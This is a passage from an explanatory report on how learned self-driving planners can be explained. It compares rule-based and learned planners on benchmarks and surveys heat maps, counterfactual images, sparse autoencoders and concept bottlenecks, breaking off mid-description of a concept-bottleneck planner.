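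De Haan and colleagues propose a more general method. They train a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then let it play with different subsets and keep the subset that scores best. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, but they needed only tens of attempts in the simpler tasks because they estimated each input's contribution separately. The method recovered most of the lost performance in the games. They had not tried it on realistic driving, where the attempts would have to take place in a simulator because some would end in a crash.

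Engineers have not solved the problem since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists later cases, including driving policies that learn to keep a car stopped when its speed reads zero, and calls such failures a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Each case has needed its own fix or an expensive procedure in which an expert corrects the policy as it runs. One earlier paper it cites attributes the failures to the policy's own errors, which carry it into situations the recordings do not cover, rather than to causal confusion.

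### Why developers accepted the loss

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA knew they were giving up interpretability. They wrote that their main motivation was to avoid having to pick out features such as lane markings and guard rails and then write "if, then, else" rules about them. They argued that people choose intermediate steps like lane detection partly because they are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best driving. A network that adjusts all its steps together can learn whichever ones help it steer. PilotNet also drove on unpaved roads and in car parks, where a lane detector would find no lanes.

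Engineers had hardly any alternative to machine learning for perception. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that people learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and conclude that software may have to do the same. Their objection to end-to-end models concerns the rest of the driving task, for which engineers can write rules and have done so.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports that people in the industry commonly speak of a "safety-explainability trade-off". The argument is that a modular stack is easier to trace and debug but passes errors from one module to the next, while an end-to-end model is harder to explain but drives more safely because all of it is trained for the final task. If so, learned planners should outperform hand-written ones in the same traffic.

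### Written planners against learned ones

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, made that comparison on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. One of their written planners was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following another car that dates from 2000:

dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

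Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s\* a safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. With a = 1, v = 10, v₀ = 15, δ = 4 and s\* = 10, a gap of 20 metres gives an acceleration of 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 metres per second squared. A gap of 8 metres changes only the last term, giving 1 − 0.20 − 1.56 = −0.76, so it is clear that the car slows because the gap is shorter.

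Dauner and colleagues extended this into a planner called PDM-Closed. It uses the formula with five target speeds and three sideways positions to produce 15 candidate trajectories, and assumes other road users keep a constant velocity. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and chooses the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort, much as Boss chose its paths. If even the best candidate leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

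The simulator scores driving from 0 to 100, once with other cars that react and once with cars that repeat their recorded movements. A separate score measures how closely a planner's trajectory matches the human driver's.

| Planner | Kind | Driving, others react | Driving, others replay | Match with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
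| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, no data on other road users | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM | Written | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92 | 93 | 42 |

Both hand-written planners drove better than all the learned ones. Of all the planners, PDM-Open matched the human driver most closely. It is a small network that receives only the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route, so it has no information about pedestrians and cannot brake for them. A low imitation loss is therefore poor evidence that a planner takes account of the right things, or even that it drives well.

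The comparison favoured written rules in some ways. Every planner received a detailed map and the exact position of every road user, so the comparison did not test perception. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and its scoring formula closely resembles the one nuPlan uses to grade planners. The plain IDM formula lacks this last advantage but still outperformed the learned planners.

By 2026 learned planners had caught up on this benchmark. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a learned planner called GIGAFLOW at 93.8 in reactive traffic, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW learned by trial and reward in simulated traffic and used none of the recorded driving. FlowDrive scored 85.4, the highest in the comparison among planners that learned from recordings.

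Le Large and colleagues achieved the highest score, 94.2, by running PDM-Closed alongside a version of FlowDrive that has some written rules of its own. At each step, a written check discards any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, and a written formula picks the better of those left. Without the check, at-fault collisions rose from 16 to 40 in 1,118 scenarios. An engineer can look up why one trajectory was chosen over the other at any step. But FlowDrive proposed the chosen trajectory in about 71 percent of steps, and an engineer cannot tell from the record why the network proposed it.

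*Dash2Sim* (2026) tested a claim developers often make for learned planners, that they cope better with unfamiliar situations. It ran planners trained on nuPlan through roadworks simulated from dashcam videos. PDM-Closed, a written planner, drove very conservatively but scored 20 to 35 points more than the purely learned planners in traffic that did not react to the vehicle. A learned planner with a written safety mechanism did best. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a newer written planner that significantly outperforms PDM-Closed.

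All these planners still received perfect information about their surroundings, which no real car has. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) removed that advantage. Look kept the perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model with separate trained stages, and replaced only its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook methods. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. Nine of the sixteen beat UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The best textbook planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for the learned planner.

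Replacing the planner also showed where some of the faults lay. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner finished the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look does not establish whether perception or planning was to blame. The textbook planner did no better against cars that steered straight at the vehicle, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which were wrong. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the textbook planner's lead over UniAD does not extend to every learned system.

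In perception, developers do have to give up readable rules to get good performance. The evidence up to 2026 does not show that this is true of planning, since the best results on nuPlan come from combining rules with learned components. Those results are simulator scores, so they do not show how rule-based and learned planners would compare on public roads.

### The comparison with human drivers

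A defender of learned control can point out that people cannot explain their driving faithfully either. A driver may sincerely report braking for a child on the kerb after in fact reacting to brake lights ahead. According to NHTSA, many of the Toyota drivers who blamed their cars had pressed the wrong pedal. Licensing authorities test whether people can drive and do not require them to explain correctly how their brains produce their actions. The defender can argue that it is therefore unreasonable to expect more of a network.

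The objection does correct an exaggeration about how much explainability was lost. The drawings of an older car never explained the driver's judgement, so a network that takes over that judgement replaces something that was already opaque. Explainability has been lost only in comparison with hand-written driving software such as Boss's.

A driving test that is enough for a person is not necessarily enough for a network. An examiner who watches a learner stop for three pedestrians can expect the learner to stop for a fourth, because people see in much the same way and do not want to hurt anyone. Nobody has grounds to assume this of a trained policy, even policy B, which stopped for every pedestrian in the recordings. A shortcut in a trained policy can also endanger more people than one driver's bad habit, because it is present in every car that runs the same weights.

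Investigators can test a network's decision in a way they cannot test a human driver's. If they have the recorded frames and the weights, they can run the network on the original image and on as many altered copies as they like, such as one with a child removed from the kerb.

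## Explaining a trained driving network after the fact, 2016 to 2026

An engineer who can rerun a network on altered images still has to choose what to alter, and a road scene can be altered in thousands of ways. Post-hoc explanations, in which a separate method accounts for a trained network's output, can narrow the choice.

### Heat maps and the pixel-shift test

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to the output. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe one that NVIDIA built to debug networks that steer cars. Each convolutional layer in such a network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly the layer responded at each place in the image. The deepest maps contain the least irrelevant detail but are coarse, while the early ones are sharp but cluttered. VisualBackProp combines them in four steps:

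1. Average the feature maps within each layer, so that each layer has a single map.
2. Enlarge the deepest layer's map to the size of the map before it.
3. Multiply the two maps, position by position.
4. Enlarge the product and repeat with each earlier layer, until the result is the size of the camera image.

A place stays bright only if every layer responded there. Suppose three layers, from first to last, respond to a lane marking with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and to a patch of sky with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The products are 0.36 for the marking and 0.003 for the sky, so the marking ends up far brighter even though the first layer responded more to the sky.

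The calculation took 2 milliseconds per image, about a twelfth of the time an earlier method needed for similar maps, so it could run while the car was driving. When the left lane marking disappeared between two consecutive frames, the highlight moved to the right one. On a sharp bend that the network steered badly, the map highlighted a poor cue. An engineer could use such a map to decide which recordings to collect next.

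Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, tested whether the areas highlighted in PilotNet's heat maps controlled its steering. They took every pixel above a brightness threshold in the heat map, widened these areas by 30 pixels, and moved them sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place. They then moved the rest of the image and left the highlighted areas in place. Across 200 images, moving the highlighted areas changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, and moving the background changed it much less.

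This is good evidence that most of what determines PilotNet's steering lies inside the highlighted areas. It does not show which object matters, because lane markings, parked cars and the grass verge all moved together. In one image the map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, of a kind the team believed had never appeared in the training data. The highlight shows that the convolutional layers responded to the vehicle, but testing whether PilotNet would steer around it would require moving or removing that vehicle alone.

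### Attention maps with causal filtering

VisualBackProp works on a finished network. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the map into the network's own calculation. Their network divides the image into a grid of 200 positions and gives each a score fᵢ, which it converts into an attention weight:

αᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

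The weights add up to 1. With only three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, they would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies the features at each position by that position's weight before it calculates the steering, so a position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. A high weight is less informative, because the later layers may not use those features.

Kim and Canny therefore added a filter. It scatters 500 random points over the image, more densely where attention is high, and groups them into blobs. It then blacks out one blob at a time and measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes. If the prediction does not get worse, the filter removes the blob from the attention map. It removed 62 percent of the blobs on one set of recordings and 58 percent on another, so the unfiltered map would have shown a passenger more false causes than real ones.

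Adding attention barely changed accuracy. On the first set of recordings, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees for a network like PilotNet. However, attention maps are not always usable. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a learned planner, but the resulting maps were too vague to make the planner more interpretable.

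Blacking out one blob at a time can also discard a real cause. If the network can steer by either lane line alone, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so the filter drops both. A black patch is unlike anything in the training images, and the network may react to the patch itself.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, reduce both problems by blurring a random selection of image patches, rerunning the network, and repeating this many times. A patch's score is the average squared change in the action over the runs in which that patch was blurred. In the lane-line example, suppose each patch is blurred in half of the runs, and the squared change is 1 when both lines are blurred and 0 otherwise. Each line then scores 0.5, because the other line is also blurred in half of its runs. A patch of sky scores 0.25, because both lines are blurred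 in a quarter of its runs. The lines therefore score higher than the sky, even though blurring either line alone doesn't change the action.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on models that control robot arms using images and a written instruction. They also calculated the share of the highest-scoring patches that lay in irrelevant background, and found that it predicted how well a model coped with unfamiliar conditions. A similar measure for driving would be useful because engineers could calculate it before a car met those conditions on the road.

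### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

A heat map can look right even if it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network learned, so a faithful map should change completely. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

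Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each pixel, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training.

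Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. After randomisation, the signs of the values in these maps no longer matched the originals, but a bird in the picture was still recognisable. This is partly because a black pixel has a value of zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are, and the outline of a bright object on a dark background survives.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the original check depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. Road scenes also contain many objects, so a method that fails the original check might still work on them. Engineers would have to establish this for each driving network,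 and they have no correct map to compare with.

The edge-detector result matters for driving because lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all strong edges. People also expect a driving network to use these features, so a map that highlights them looks plausible whether or not the network used them.

VisualBackProp would fail part of the check because it uses only the convolutional layers. Randomising PilotNet's last three layers would make the car steer wildly but leave the heat map unchanged. The pixel-shift test is better evidence than the map because it measures the steering. But Bojarski and colleagues did not run the same test on areas picked out by an edge detector, and those areas might also have passed if widened by 30 pixels.

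### Searching for the image that changes the decision

A counterfactual image is the original image with the smallest meaningful change that makes the network give a different answer. It shows whether a traffic light's colour mattered, whereas a heat map may highlight the light without showing this.

A computer that simply searches for the smallest change in pixels will find faint noise that flips the decision and that people cannot see. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX* (2022), avoid this by searching only among images that a generator can draw. The generator is a second network, trained on street scenes, that turns a code z into a picture. One part of the code sets the appearance of the cars, another that of the road, and so on for 20 categories, while the layout of the scene stays fixed. The search looks for the code that minimises

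L_decision + λ·L_dist

L_decision is small when the network being explained gives the desired new answer with high confidence. L_dist is the squared distance between the new code and the original one, and λ, set at 0.3, determines how heavily a large edit counts against a candidate. Suppose the network says "stop" at a red light behind a braking car, and the search wants "move forward". With invented numbers, where L_decision is the negative logarithm of the probability of "move forward", four candidates might compare like this:

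| Edit | Probability of "move forward" | L_decision | L_dist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Light turns green | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Light turns green, car's brake lights go off | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Green gleam on a building | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.66 |

The search selects the green light. If λ were 1, it would select the gleam on the building instead, with a total of 1.01 against 1.22. The explanation therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ.

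The gleam example is based on a finding by Jacob and colleagues. They applied STEEX to a classifier that decides whether a car may move forward, and let the search alter only one category at a time. Turning the light green flipped the decision even when a stopped car blocked the way. Green or red gleams on the fronts of buildings could also flip it. Both results suggest faults that an engineer would want to investigate and that a heat map would not make obvious.

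STEEX cannot move objects in a scene, so it cannot show whether the distance to the car ahead matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that builds each scene from 40 blobs and represents each blob's position and appearance with separate numbers. In one scene, the classifier predicted that the car could turn left. OCTET flipped this prediction by moving a yellow car, and also by painting a double line on the road.

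Zemni and colleagues then tested whether such images help people. They trained a classifier to judge whether a car could turn right, but deliberately made its answer also depend on cars on the left side of the road. Forty people studied examples of its decisions, and half also saw OCTET's counterfactual images. Everyone then predicted the classifier's answers on new scenes.

| | With counterfactual images | Without |
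|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mentioned the left side when describing the classifier | 65% | 0% |

Participants who did not see the images did barely better than guessing. This is stronger evidence than a survey of whether people find an explanation convincing, because participants had to predict what the classifier would do. Even so, about a third of those who saw the images missed the flaw.

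*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) presents a further step called GIFT. One model describes in words what changed in each of many counterfactual images, and a language model proposes general causes from the descriptions. For the flawed classifier, the proposals included a wet road, a bright dashboard and dense traffic in the left lane. GIFT then tests these guesses by editing each proposed cause into or out of new images and measuring how often the classifier's answer changes. Traffic in the left lane scored 47 on a scale from 0, for no effect, to 100.

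### When the edit is unrealistic

The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the edits. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) used a general-purpose image generator to edit street scenes. Its edits flipped the decision 81.8 percent of the time, against 99.5 percent for STEEX, and altered most of the picture. If the sky, the road and the parked cars change along with the traffic light, the flip does not show that the light mattered.

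More precise generators have a milder form of the same fault. They cannot redraw the original scene perfectly, so regions the search was not supposed to change also differ slightly. Zemni and colleagues therefore adjust the redrawn scene until the classifier treats it like the original before editing it. A high success rate at flipping decisions is not reassuring by itself, since invisible noise also flips them very reliably. The gleams on the buildings may reveal a real fault in the classifier, or they may work much like that noise. Engineers could find out which by filming a real building lit by a green sign.

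These studies also explain simpler networks than the ones that drive cars. The classifiers give a yes-or-no output for a single image, whereas a driving policy produces a trajectory, often from several seconds of video. Zemni and colleagues extended OCTET to a network that marks the drivable part of the road, so the search is not limited to yes-or-no outputs. To apply it to a planner, researchers would have to define what counts as a different decision, such as a trajectory that stops before the crossing.

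### Reading and changing the values inside

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a network calculates between input and output. The simplest tool is a probe. An engineer records these numbers for thousands of frames and fits a simple formula that uses them to predict something known, such as the car's speed. If the formula works on new frames, the numbers contain information about the speed, but the network may not use it. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw of probing.

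To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the internal values that represent it and see whether the output changes. *Words in Motion* (2024) applies this to networks that predict how road users will move. It collects examples with opposite features, takes the differences between their internal values, and condenses these into one list of numbers called a control vector. If fast cars typically produce the values (2, 5, 1) and slow cars (2, 1, 1), the control vector is (0, 4, 0). Adding half of it to a slow car's values gives (2, 3, 1), and the prediction should show the car moving faster. An engineer has to choose the pair of features in advance, so a control vector for speed would not have revealed the dashboard lamp.

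A sparse autoencoder does not need such a choice. Single values inside a network are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the list of internal values x as

x ≈ Dz

Here z is a much longer list in which all but a few entries are zero, and each column of D is the pattern of internal values that goes with one entry of z. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reproduce x as closely as possible, while the driving network stays unchanged. Researchers hope that each entry of z, called a feature, will then correspond to one thing, such as a red light.

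In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) placed one just before the scoring stage of planners that propose many trajectories and score each for properties such as collision risk and obeying traffic lights. They named each feature by looking at the scenes that activated it most. To measure a feature's influence, they replaced its value with its average over all scenes and recalculated the scores. If a trajectory's traffic-light score fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the feature's influence on that score would be 0.3. Suppressing features associated with errors improved the planners' results on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining.

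That partly restores an ability that training had removed, because engineers could trace a fault to one component and change it without adjusting every weight. However, no one designed the component to a specification. A person names it by interpreting a set of pictures, and whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce stays unexplained.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that receives one camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction to go left, right or straight on. Features active in the same scenes fell into four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, and slow and fast driving straight ahead. The researchers could recover the route instruction from the most active group alone 98.3 percent of the time. The planner had received that instruction as an input, so the result mainly confirms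 that the method can find information already known to be there.

In a more informative test, they then ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with three instructions and two records of past motion, and calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input. The image accounted for 14.3 percent by itself and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining variation, about two thirds, came from the instruction and past motion alone. The exact split depends on the instructions and motions they chose, but a heat map could not have shown it because heat maps cover only the image.

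Gagvani and colleagues also edited traffic lights and stop signs in the images and found features that responded consistently. Turning single features up or down shifted the planned path sideways, changed its curvature or altered the braking, and each effect changed steadily in one direction. By November 2026, *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) had applied related methods to driving world models, which are networks that predict how a whole scene will develop.

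### What the methods would find in policy B

Suppose a car running policy B, which brakes only when the dashboard lamp is lit, hits a pedestrian while the lamp is off. An investigator has the policy's weights, the frames from the crash and the training recordings, but does not suspect the lamp.

| Method | What it can establish | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Where in the image the network responds strongly | Highlights the pedestrian, who has clear edges |
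| Masking | Whether a region affected this output | The pedestrian had no effect |
| Counterfactual image | A change that would have altered the output | Lighting the lamp makes the car brake |
| Sparse autoencoder | An internal quantity that affects the output | A feature that controls braking |

The heat map would mislead the investigator, who might conclude that the network had detected the pedestrian and decided not to brake. Masking would correct that mistake but would not reveal the lamp, because covering an unlit lamp also leaves the network's output unchanged. The counterfactual search would find the lamp if its generator could draw one.

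The autoencoder's result is easy to misread because, in the training recordings, the lamp was lit in exactly the frames that contained a pedestrian. An engineer who named the braking feature from the scenes that activated it most would see a pedestrian in every one and might well label it "pedestrian". Suppressing the feature would release the brake, which would seem to confirm the label. The mistake would show only in a frame with a pedestrian but no lit lamp, or a lit lamp but no pedestrian.

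Even the counterfactual image only partly explains the crash. It shows that the car would have braked in this frame if the lamp had been lit, but the investigator would need to make many more edits to learn whether the same is true at night or for cyclists. To explain why the network depends on the lamp, the investigator would have to go back to the recordings and notice that the lamp and the pedestrians always appeared together.

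## Learned planners built with readable parts, 2018 to 2026

Policy B, which brakes for a dashboard lamp instead of pedestrians, was hard to investigate because nothing between its input and its output was labeled. Designers can reduce this work by making part of a learned planner readable before it drives. They can keep the policy very small, have the network output the objects and lanes it detects, or force every decision to pass through concepts such as "close to cyclist".

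### Decision trees copied from networks

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a tree for following traffic, the first question might be whether the gap is under 15 metres, and the second whether the closing speed is above 3 metres per second. If both answers are yes, the car brakes, and those answers are the explanation for the braking.

Networks are easier than trees to train by trial and reward. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama therefore introduced VIPER, a method that starts from a trained network and copies its behaviour into a tree:

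1. Run the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Look up the network's preferred action in each situation.
3. Fit a new tree to the recorded situations, giving more weight to those where a wrong action is costly.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

Because the recordings include the tree's own mistakes, the tree can learn to recover from them. NVIDIA used side cameras for the same purpose with PilotNet. The weight of a situation s is

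w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the future reward the network predicts if the car takes action a. V(s) is the prediction for the best action, the minimum is the prediction for the worst, and the weight is the difference between them. On an empty road, driving on might be worth 10 and braking 9, so the weight is 1. Behind a stopped lorry, braking might be worth 8 and driving on −92, so the weight is 100. If the tree can have only a few splits, training will therefore use them to choose the right action behind the lorry.

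For a simplified version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, counting both questions and endpoints. The tree was small enough for an automatic prover to check every case, and the prover found a starting position from which the paddle could miss the ball. The researchers fixed the fault by adding a question at the top of the tree, a kind of repair that engineers cannot make to PilotNet.

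The trees grow quickly as the task gets more complex. The tree for Atari Pong had 769 nodes, even though its inputs were already named quantities such as the ball's position and speed. A car on a busy street has to deal with dozens of road users, each with its own position and speed. A tree with ten questions on every route can have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endpoints. An investigator can still explain a single event by reading ten answers, but a reviewer would struggle to understand the whole tree.

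In practice, a driving tree also needs a trained network to supply its named inputs, such as the gap and the closing speed. A tree that worked directly on a camera image would test the brightness of single pixels, and those tests would be easy to read but would explain very little.

A tree's explanations are faithful only if the tree itself controls the vehicle. If the network stays in control and engineers only consult the tree, the tree is the kind of second model Rudin warned about.

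### Nineteen control neurons

Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues kept the camera image as the input and shrank the part of the network that makes the decision. Their neural circuit policies, published in 2020, have a wiring pattern inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Convolutional layers reduce the image to 32 features, and 19 neurons with 253 connections turn these into a steering command.

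Each neuron has an activity x that changes over time. In simplified form,

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

Here f is the strength of the incoming signal, A is the level towards which the signal pushes the activity x, and τ sets how slowly x fades when there is no signal. If τ is 1 second, A is 1 and f is 4, the activity settles at 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8 with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, then fades with a time constant of 1 second when the signal stops. An engineer can plot all 19 activities as the car takes a bend and see which neurons pushed the steering to the left.

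At one connection a second, a person could check all 253 in just over four minutes, whereas PilotNet has about 27 million connections. The count of 253 excludes the network's convolutional layers, which are much larger than the part counted and no easier to read than PilotNet's. The 32 features have no names, so an engineer might establish that the car steered left because feature 12 rose, but not whether feature 12 responds to the kerb, the lane marking or a shadow.

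The policy was also used only for lane keeping. Its success with nineteen neurons is weak evidence that so few could handle a junction with cyclists and oncoming traffic.

### Objects on a display

Developers of larger models have mostly given up on making the whole calculation readable and have instead added readable intermediate outputs. The best-known research example is UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues presented in 2023. Engineers train it as a whole, but it has separate stages for tracking objects, mapping lanes, forecasting other road users' movements, predicting which areas they will occupy, and planning. Each stage before planning can produce output that a person can inspect, such as a box around a car.

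This looks much like the modular stack in Boss, but the stages mainly pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers with no individual names. Suppose a network has computed an embedding h. One part, D, turns it into a list of objects for the display, and another, P, turns it into a trajectory:

objects = D(h)

trajectory = P(h)

The list of objects does not appear in the second equation, so the planner does not use it. Both outputs come from the same embedding but may depend on different numbers in it. In a toy embedding with only two numbers, D shows a pedestrian if h₁ is above 0.5, and P brakes if h₂ is above 0.5.

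| h₁ | h₂ | Display | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Pedestrian | Brakes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Pedestrian | Drives on |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Empty road | Brakes |

If h₁ and h₂ rose together throughout the training recordings, a passenger might ride for weeks and see only the case in the first row. The passenger would reasonably conclude that the car brakes for the pedestrians on its display. Policy B could have such a display too, and it would show the pedestrian clearly even though the car did not brake.

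With Boss, an engineer could delete a car from the object list and rerun the planner to see whether the decision changed. Here, deleting the pedestrian from the list changes only the display. UniAD is a partial exception, because its final step shifts the planned trajectory away from areas that the network predicts will be occupied, and this prediction is readable. An engineer can edit the predicted areas and measure how far the trajectory moves, but this does not explain why the network planned the original trajectory.

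Readable outputs help engineers even when the planner does not use them. Look could install textbook planners in UniAD, and so trace some collisions to its learned planner, only because UniAD's earlier stages produce objects and forecasts that textbook planners can use.

Some newer research models drop these outputs and go straight from images to a trajectory. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, DrivoR, whose readable part is the scores it uses to choose a trajectory. It generates candidate trajectories and predicts separate scores for each, for qualities such as safety and efficiency. An engineer might find that a quick trajectory was rejected because its predicted safety was 0.6, against 0.9 for a slower one. The scores explain the choice between the two, but it is as hard to find out why the network predicted 0.6 as it is to find out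 why PilotNet produced a steering command.

### What the companies have built

Companies that sell or operate self-driving systems disagree about how much structure to keep. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design behind its driverless taxis. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. Both feed a decoder that forecasts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories. Embeddings connect the components, supplemented by a readable layer of objects and road layout. Waymo says it uses this layer to check trajectories in the car, run simulations and grade the driving. None of these uses requires the planner to base its choice on the displayed objects.

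General Motors describes a similar compromise in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), in which the planner receives decoded objects and a map as well as the embeddings. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, argues that this makes behaviour "explainable to engineers and regulators" and failures easier to attribute. The decoded objects support that argument, since an engineer can delete one from the planner's input and rerun the planner. But the embeddings may still encode the deleted object. If the car still brakes, the engineer cannot tell whether the object was irrelevant or the planner got it from the embeddings. GM could measure how often each input affects the planner's behaviour, but Agarwal gives no such figures.

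Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts that the company scrapped its older code after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult", as its AI chief Ashok Elluswamy put it. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) reports on a talk in which Elluswamy described a network that drives the car from its camera images. Elluswamy has also said that the network can produce readable intermediate outputs for debugging. These would help an engineer see what information the network has extracted, but the same doubt remains about whether it used that information to drive.

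Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Wayve and Waabi with Tesla. Wayve, a London company, is offering its learned system to carmakers. It has raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

These camps differ less than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data to trajectories, objects and road layout. Its object list and its trajectory are parallel outputs of one network, like D(h) and P(h). A company can therefore have both an end-to-end model and a detailed display, but nobody can determine from the display alone which inputs determined the trajectory.

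In August 2026 Waymo argued publicly against relying on a single network. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that systems going from pixels to steering commands "run the risk of black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems, but they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has more driverless experience than anyone else. It also has a commercial interest, since the standards it wants would favour its head start, according to Axios. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That result reflects the whole system, including lidar, radar and detailed maps, so it does not show how much the readable parts contribute.

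### What a guardrail explains

Waymo and GM both add guardrails, which check the planner's trajectory against fixed limits and overrule the planner if the trajectory breaks one. The RSS minimum distance could serve as such a limit. In the earlier case, the minimum at 20 metres per second was about 43 metres, so the guardrail would reject a trajectory that closes the gap to 35 metres, and the car would brake. The braking can be explained completely, down to the arithmetic, and the explanation supports the counterfactual that the trajectory would have passed if the minimum had been 30 metres.

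However, the explanation covers only the rejection, not why the planner proposed the trajectory. On an ordinary journey, the guardrail may reject nothing for hours. The record then shows that each chosen trajectory stayed within the limits, which was probably also true of many trajectories the planner did not choose. Agarwal similarly concludes that guardrails around an end-to-end model make it safer, but engineers still find its decisions hard to inspect.

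Like RSS, a guardrail depends on correct perception. If the perception system detects a car that isn't there, the guardrail will brake on an empty road, and its log will correctly record that the gap to the detected car was too short. An investigator would still have to explain the false detection, a problem similar to the changing labels in Tempe.

Waymo's guardrail is at least partly learned. The company calls it "a separate, AI-based safety system" and says it checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, using reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A second trained system may well catch the first one's errors, but if it judges whether a trajectory breaks a traffic law, engineers need an explanation of why it rejected the trajectory as well as of the original plan.

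### Choosing a trajectory through concepts

A concept bottleneck prevents a planner from bypassing its readable parts. The network first calculates a value for each of a set of named concepts, and the rest of the calculation receives only those values. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, used one to predict vehicle control commands. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, fitted one to an existing planner and put it in a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

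The original planner had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It receives a list of detected objects from a separate perception module and works in four steps:

1. An encoder H turns the scene s into an embedding h.
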